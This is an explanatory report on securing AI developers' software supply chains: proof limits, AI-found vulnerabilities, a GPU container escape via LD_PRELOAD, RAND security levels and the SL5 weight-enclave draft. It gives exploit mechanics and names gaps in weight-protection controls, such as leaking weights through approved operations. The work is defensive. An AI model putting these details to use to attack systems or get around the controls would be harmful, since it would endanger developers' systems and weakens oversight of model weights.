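Even if all 15 of the study's named researchers worked on it full-time for a month, it took little more than one person-year of labor, plus the cost of running the model. But the two projects proved very different things. A decoder that always returned a black image would satisfy the property in the right-hand column. The comparison shows that basic safety proofs have become cheap, but it is weaker evidence of what a proof as complete as seL4's would cost.

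The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and a typical one has about 600,000. People won't read them and don't need to. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still have to read the property being proved and the assumptions behind it.

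### What a proof covers in one small parser

A file in the safetensors format for model weights, described earlier, starts with eight bytes that give the length of its header. Suppose a loader written in C opens a file of *s* bytes whose stated header length is *n*. Before reading the header, the loader checks that 8 + *n* ≤ *s*.

The check has a subtle flaw. A 64-bit number wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 8, then 8 + *n* comes out as 0. The check passes, and the loader tries to read far more data than the file contains. Only eight of the roughly 18 quintillion possible values of *n* cause this. Random inputs would almost never include one, but a good fuzzer probably would because it deliberately tries extreme values.

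A memory-safety proof has to cover every value, so it would fail until the developer corrected the check. The corrected version first makes sure that *s* is at least 8, then checks that *n* ≤ *s* − 8. After that, the proof would establish that no file of the permitted size can make the loader read or write outside its memory. The loader could still fail in other ways:

| Gap | How the loader could still fail |
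|---|---|
| The property is too narrow | Two arrays in the header have the same name. A scanner checks one of them and the loader uses the other |
| The specification has a wrong assumption | The proof assumes files under 64 megabytes, but the company loads files of many gigabytes |
| Some code is outside the proof | The library that reads the JSON header has a flaw |
| The compiler makes a mistake | The source code is correct but the compiled program is not |
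| The hardware differs from the model | A processor fault changes a value, or the timing of memory accesses reveals secret data |
| A later release changes the code | A developer adds support for compressed arrays, and the proof still describes the old version |

Limits on the message size a proof covers are a practical problem for AI developers because model files are so large. Anthropic's list includes another wolfSSL flaw, in which a 32-bit counter wrapped around to zero and allowed forgeries, but only on messages larger than 4 gibibytes. A proof limited to 64 megabytes would not cover that case.

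The compression library lean-zip, which AI agents wrote and verified in the proof language Lean, is a real example of a proof that rests on unproved code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had a Claude agent fuzz the library more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When a program asked for *n* bytes, the runtime added 24 to *n* without checking whether the sum would start again from zero, the same mistake as in the imaginary loader. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug.

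The same small file could also crash lean-zip's unverified archive reader. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing data under a gigabyte returns the original. This covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

Proving the compiled program instead of the source means the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Anthropic and Theorem did this for RISC-V, but most servers have x86 or Arm processors, so a company using those servers would run different machine code from the code that was proved. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published.

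Nobody can prove that a specification expresses what its writers meant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification and model becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the gate supports their point. If its specification required two valid signatures but not two different signers, code proven to meet it could still let one approver sign twice.

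A specification can also come to differ from the running code. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and others, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The system exists as a paper, a formal protocol and working code, and the team does not promise that the three match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). But it includes a slow, verified program for checking replies and a fast one in C++, and the two gave the same results on every test. A company could likewise prove a simple version of the loader correct and compare the production version with it.

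### How AI vulnerability discovery changes the schedule

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month or so. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. By 2 November, its counts for these projects, which include findings by other Claude models, were as follows:

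| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, many without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is more critical. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes in the project's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates. The maintainer of cURL, a program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 described no vulnerability. Anthropic's higher figure includes fixes released without a public advisory, which may explain part of the difference. By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small share of what the models found.

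How much Mythos Preview added is disputed. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), a June review of the public evidence for the research institute Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated* (Vicens), a researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". Judging by the logic-bug study, later models have also improved at finding bugs.

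Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 managed two. The results show that restricting privileges is still worth the effort, but they don't measure how easily Firefox users could be attacked, because the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences. In a separate test, Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of the machine in under a day, for less than $2,000.

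A company protecting a critical action therefore can't wait for a monthly maintenance day or a full cooldown to patch known flaws. Restrictions should come before any long search for flaws, because they take only days to put in place and limit the damage from flaws that someone else finds first. The company also needs to repeat its review with each new generation of models, because code that passed an earlier review may not pass again.

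The company should also avoid depending on outside maintainers for urgent fixes. High- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, users of Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these businesses fixing their own code. A company that keeps a small copy of a library can likewise write a fix, test it and install it the same day.

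A company should not sort the work by the model's own severity ratings. Mythos Preview rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, but independent scorers and the maintainers kept only one in that category. To exploit one of the flaws, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential. A company that has worked out its reach set can identify such requirements, which a model cannot determine from source code alone.

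### Why updates reopen finished work

The work in each stage applies only to the version it was done on. A new release can add a system call that the restrictions block, a parser that nobody has fuzzed or an unsafe section in Rust code. A proof covers only the exact program it was written for, and changing one function can break the proofs of every function that relies on it. Even security fixes need review. OpenSSH 10.5, for example, closed one route to the unused code but left two others open.

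Small code is therefore cheaper twice over. It takes less work to harden, and it usually needs fewer updates because it has fewer features to extend and repair. Suppose hardening costs *c* per line, a component has *L* lines, and each of its *u* updates a year forces the company to repeat a share *r* of the work. The cost in the first year is then

*c* × *L* × (1 + *u* × *r*).

Suppose the work of hardening code is proportional to its length, and each update requires redoing a tenth of that work. A 50,000-line library updated twelve times a year is 100 times as long as a 500-line loader updated once a year, but hardening it and keeping it hardened for the first year takes 200 times as much work.

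Automation lowers *c*. A build server can run the saved fuzzing inputs and recheck the proofs for each new version, and an AI model can often repair a proof that no longer works. If the model cannot repair the proof, the release should stop, because otherwise a developer under time pressure may weaken the specification until the proof passes. Edits to the specification should therefore require two people, as changes to the mirror's rules do.

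Proof also reduces the number of urgent updates. If the loader has been proved to have no memory errors, the company can skip new versions that only fix memory errors elsewhere in the original library, as long as someone still reads the advisories for other kinds of flaw.

### GPU drivers, firmware and vendor libraries

These methods work least well on the software most essential to running large models. Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its driver that runs in the Linux kernel, but much of the driver's work happens in closed firmware on the GPU, and libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN are also closed. Outsiders can fuzz the interfaces but cannot easily see which parts of the firmware their tests reach, and only Nvidia can rewrite the closed code. Compiled programs can be formally verified without their source, but cuDNN is probably too large for this at present.

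The software that connects containers to GPUs also adds risk. When a container starts, the Nvidia Container Toolkit runs a helper program on the host, with high privileges, to make the GPU driver available inside the container. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, whose severity Nvidia rated 9.0 out of 10. The helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, including LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts. The helper also ran with the container's files as its working folder, so an attacker could put a hostile library in the image and have the privileged helper load it. A three-line image description was enough to take control of the host and any other customer's models on it.

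The flaw involved no memory error, and the helper was already written in Go, a memory-safe language, so a rewrite or a proof that the code cannot crash would not have caught it. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 and offered a workaround, which was to switch off the optional feature that used the helper. A company that did not need the feature and had already switched it off would have been safe from this flaw.

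Ordinary container software has similar problems. Anthropic's list includes a 2026 flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers, that let a malicious image write to the host's files. Companies should assume that anyone who can choose the image on a GPU machine may be able to take over the machine. They can run only approved images there, give each sensitive model its own machines, and store the passwords used for publishing and the keys to other models elsewhere. Small models can run on an ordinary processor without the GPU software.

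A large model's weights still have to be readable in GPU memory while it runs, so the driver and firmware stay in the TCB for keeping the weights secret. A tamper-resistant module for guarding weights could eventually help. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked such a module eighth in importance, just ahead of formal verification. The module would have its own firmware, ideally short enough to prove correct, and would need that scrutiny because small security chips have flaws too. Help Net Security reports that Claude found one in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before it runs. A mistake in the update process could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware, and attestation is only as trustworthy as the firmware check.

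## What security standards ask of AI developers, and at what cost

How much of this work a company needs to do depends on who is likely to attack it. A criminal who collects passwords from anyone who installs a malicious package is a much weaker opponent than an intelligence agency with years to prepare. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND put these differences on a common scale, and later proposals have adopted its levels.

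The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, and defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about outside software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Check a program's reputation before relying on it |
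| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use as little outside code as possible in anything that accesses the weights, and keep an inventory of all software |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Run only approved applications, and require SLSA Level 3 for all software |
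| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Accept software only from in-house developers or an extremely reliable source |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks and does not consider them a complete standard or a compliance regime.

### What the levels mean for dependencies

The SL3 rule about outside code amounts to supply-chain minimisation, but another SL3 measure may be harder to meet. Any supplier whose code could reach sensitive material must have security comparable to the company's own, which at SL3 includes a security team of at least two dozen people. If a program that handles weights loads the idna package, its maintainers would need that level of security, which volunteers can't provide. A company that took this measure literally would have to drop most volunteer-run packages from such programs or take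 over responsibility for them.

SL3 also requires companies to install critical security updates on production systems within seven days. A seven-day cooldown would leave no time to review an update afterward, so a company at this level needs the exception for security fixes described earlier.

RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review at SL4 because they have many dependencies. Securing them or building an in-house alternative would take "a very significant effort". Writing and checking code has become much less work since 2024 because of AI models, so the effort is probably smaller now, but PyTorch has also kept growing. RAND also warns that SLSA does not cover a program's dependencies, which developers have to verify separately, or rule out malicious source code. The GHAPPIER attack of September 2026 exploited the second gap.

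SL4 includes one defence that still works when a malicious package is already running beside the weights. It uses hardware to limit how much data can leave the protected machines, for instance to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, and a full copy would take 20 years. Because a compressed or partial copy can still be useful to a thief, RAND advises assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller, which reduces the 20 years to two at most. The limit does not protect small secrets such as a 32-byte signing key, which could be sent out in a fraction of a second.

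In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology of the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, with strict partitions, one-way network links, minimal purpose-built features and formal methods for the most important components. Companies could build one today with proven technology. Its software would be fixed, its connectivity limited and physical access restricted, so RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training and research are much harder to secure to this level because their software changes every day.

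### Weight Enclaves

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) address that harder problem in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote the draft, version 0.1, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from AI companies. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research.

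The draft is an overlay, meaning a set of additions to an existing list of security controls. The list is NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls for US federal systems. The overlay describes two zones, one inside the other:

- **The SL5 Network** has no connection to any outside network. It can link several sites through encrypted lines, and most research happens here.
- **Weight Enclaves** are isolated areas within it, each in a single building. They hold the weights of the models that the company has designated for SL5 protection, and the systems that need direct access to those weights. These systems do training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings.

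Hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave. Anything larger has to leave on encrypted physical media.

An enclave should contain only the minimal necessary software, and the control called CM-7(5) governs what may run there. It is the allow-by-exception rule, and NIST's baselines for federal systems of moderate and high impact already include it. Thiergart and colleagues add stricter conditions. A new piece of code would reach the weights roughly as follows:

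1. A developer writes the code outside the enclave, because the draft bans interactive coding environments inside.
2. The company tests and evaluates the code with nation-state attackers in mind.
3. The company signs the code and adds it to the list of authorised software.
4. The enclave runs the code and blocks everything that is not on the list.
5. The AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) check signatures too, under a separate control, SI-7(15). The check covers even the small compiled operations that make up a model's calculations.

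Even if each operation is checked separately, a compromised host machine could run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The draft suggests having the chip's firmware verify the order of tasks, or allowing only larger, combined operations already verified not to leak. An appendix lists the feasibility of both methods for training, inference and interpretability work as an open question.

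The rules are looser in the SL5 Network outside the enclaves. Code can run there without full human review, which matters most for experiments that AI models write and run themselves. Those experiments run in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. For other software in the outer network, companies apply the allow-by-exception principle but may weigh it against development speed.

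The draft does not specify who may sign code for an enclave or how many people must agree. For code signing, CM-7(5) refers to another control, SC-12, but the draft has no entry for SC-12, and NIST's original text for that control covers managing cryptographic keys in general. The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, seven months after the first, showed the importance of such approval rules.

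The draft also doesn't define what counts as one program. Under NIST's discussion of CM-7(5), a company can authorise whole applications or individual modules, scripts and shared libraries. A company could formally comply by authorising "Python" as a single program, but this would leave the gap for malicious startup files described earlier.

### How far the draft covers software dependencies

The draft contains little about software dependencies. Its overview uses the phrase "minimal necessary software", but none of its controls defines this in a way an auditor could check. It sets no limit on packages or publishers and gives no method for deciding what is necessary. Under the draft, a company could put PyTorch and all its dependencies into an enclave if it had tested and signed them.

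The two groups of controls on acquisition and suppliers have 14 entries. Four concern accelerators, and one of those also covers shielded racks. The other ten are mainly instructions to apply SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk. That guide covers software as well as hardware, so dependencies get some coverage, but Thiergart and colleagues mostly add material about physical components. For example, CM-7(5) refers to SA-11 for how to test software, but the tests they add under SA-11 are counterfeit detection, verification of a component's origin, examination of settings and physical inspection. Fuzzing and code review appear only in NIST's original discussion.

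Some of these controls fit open-source packages badly:

- **Contracts.** SR-3(3) requires suppliers to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors. The company has no contract with idna's maintainers, so it has nothing to pass down.
- **Inventory.** NIST's text for SR-13 covers direct suppliers. The draft extends it to all suppliers but does not say whether the author of a package four imports down is one.
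- **Diversity.** SR-3(1) asks for several sources of critical components. Diversity works well for the links between sites, where traffic passes through two encryptors from different manufacturers and an attacker has to break both. In a Python process, an attacker needs only one package, so more suppliers mean more risk.

SA-20 comes closest to the methods described earlier. It calls for companies to develop critical components themselves where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and to keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain them.

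The draft is more thorough about incoming data. It requires all outside data to wait in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. Code and configuration files count as data if a model might read them, so many packages would go through this process. But the screening looks mainly for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model, such as poisoned training examples, so a conventional back door like the one in XZ Utils could pass. Both open questions that the appendix lists under supply-chain security are about data screening rather than software packages.

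These gaps are understandable because Version 0.1 deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and a company can change its software faster than its buildings. But if securing or replacing a machine-learning platform takes as much effort as RAND expected, dependencies also belong among the measures to start early.

The network design also provides some protection that the supply-chain controls do not. A build server in the SL5 Network cannot download from PyPI, so every package must enter through a controlled route. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 would have had no connection for sending out the passwords it found. Isolation would not stop malware that does its damage inside the network, for instance by altering training code or approving an export.

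### Binding rules, recommendations and drafts

Words like "must" and "required" in the SL5 Standard apply only to companies that choose to adopt it. Of the documents discussed here, only SP 800-53 is binding by default, and it binds US federal agencies. A private AI developer has to follow it only if a contract, such as one for government cloud services, requires it.

Cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the US, the UK and several other countries have issued joint guidance on AI and machine-learning supply chains. It treats data, models, software, hardware and outside services as parts of one supply chain. The guidance is for organisations that develop or deploy AI systems, most of which will never hold weights that a foreign state would spend $1 billion to steal. It is more useful to an ordinary company than the SL5 draft, but it was not written to specify how to protect frontier weights.

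NIST has been developing its own overlays, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. It proposed them, including one for AI developers, in an August 2025 concept paper and was still drafting them in early 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* favours overlays as the main route to standardisation. An overlay saves work for organisations that already follow the federal catalogue, because it lists only what they need to add or change. The foundation also recommends treating the systems where companies store checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) as highly privileged.

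NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is also a draft, released for public comment in July. It starts from the security of scientific supercomputers, whose design has strongly influenced AI data centres. It analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic security recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft also responds to a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, so parts of it could later appear in government contracts.

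### Where experts rank these measures

Gekker and colleagues asked which security work deserves priority. They interviewed senior experts to collect ideas, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored those ideas. Seven more experts judged how difficult each idea would be to carry out. "Importance" is the average rating. "Cost-effectiveness" combines importance, the effort required and how much others are already doing.

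| Measure | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 3 | Outside the top ten |
| Confidential computing | 4 | Outside the top ten |
| AI that writes more secure code | 5 | Outside the top ten |
| Tamper-proof module for weights | 8 | Outside the top ten |
| Formal verification of security properties | 9 | Outside the top ten |
| AI security standards | Outside the top ten | 7 |

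The technical measures scored well for importance but not for cost-effectiveness, presumably because they are difficult or others are already working on them. Most items on the cost-effective list are things a small group could write, such as a resource hub, incident response playbooks and a standard vocabulary.

Neither top ten has an entry for software supply chains. This is weak evidence that the experts thought dependencies unimportant, since confidential computing and formal verification both deal with part of the problem. The panel was also small, with fourteen people. Three of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in the results because they work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing to AI companies, and specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for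 signs of bias.

### Whether companies would accept the cost

One objection to SL4 and SL5 is that no AI company would adopt them, because they slow research too much and competitors would not wait. Anthropic's security team made a milder version of this argument when it built its package admission system, which had to work without halting research. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company could limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether it could limit output rates without severely harming legitimate work.

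The ban on interactive coding illustrates the objection. An interpretability researcher typically writes a few lines, looks at what happens inside the model, and writes a few more. If the researcher does this 40 times a day, and automated testing and signing take five minutes each time, the waiting adds up to more than three hours. If a person has to review every change, the researcher may manage only a handful a day. The ban therefore greatly slows work that is meant to make models safer. The problem also starts well below SL5. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, which SL3 already forbids in most settings.

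Thiergart and colleagues reply that the strictest rules apply only inside the enclaves. Researchers can try ideas quickly in the outer network, and only code that needs the protected weights has to be tested and signed. The enclaves can also send out high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models carry out in the outer network.

The second part of their reply is that companies should start early on buildings, chip features and staff vetting, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They do not ask companies to operate at SL5 now. Chip makers, for example, have to include security features before they finalise a design, so customers have to ask for those features before then. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort with the same goal.

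Preparing early is a good answer to the competition part of the objection, since a company gives up little speed until it decides to switch. Confining the strict rules to the enclaves is only a partial answer, because training takes place inside them and training code changes often. Even the "looser" outer network has no internet connection, so a researcher there could not download a new library from PyPI to try for a few hours. Because each enclave has to fit in one building and cannot connect directly to another, training a model across several sites may become infeasible, as the paper acknowledges. The SL5 Network also has no publicly accessible parts, so it makes no provision for selling access to a protected model over the internet. The paper expects such sales to matter less as companies earn more from automated research, but that is a large assumption for a company that depends on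 its customers.

Better tools could remove some of the burden on researchers. The company could sign an interpretability tool once and let researchers send it different settings, so that they would not need new code for each new question. RAND suggests something similar for fine-tuning, where researchers would exchange inputs, outputs and gradients (the numbers that guide training) with the model without reading its weights. Each tool would still need careful review. RAND describes a function that returns one weight at a time, which looks harmless but reveals the whole model if someone calls it often enough.

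As of 2026, there is little evidence that AI developers have adopted the standards, and most of it shows only interest in them. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind for their contributions, but says that this does not imply endorsement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. It also says that, on the present course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach that level.

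Practice at the lower levels is mixed. A later RAND report on protecting the ideas behind AI models suggests that most frontier developers might already follow these measures. But a speaker on data-centre security said in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 already rules out. Software companies in general are also at an early stage of defending against supply-chain attacks. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) found from interviews that the most widely adopted security tasks were ones companies had introduced before these attacks became a concern. Tasks aimed at attacks through components and build systems were much less established.

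Companies seem to adopt individual measures without adopting a whole level. Anthropic's admission system requires a decision on each outside package, much as CM-7(5) does for programs. The company also announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights.

Standards bodies are also working on less demanding targets than SL5. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 overlay, an SL3 standard from RAND, and a framework for data-centre standards from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. More developers would probably adopt an SL3 standard, since it would not require an air gap or a new building. It might also do more to secure dependencies in the short term, because SL3 is the lowest level at which RAND asks companies to keep outside code away from the weights.
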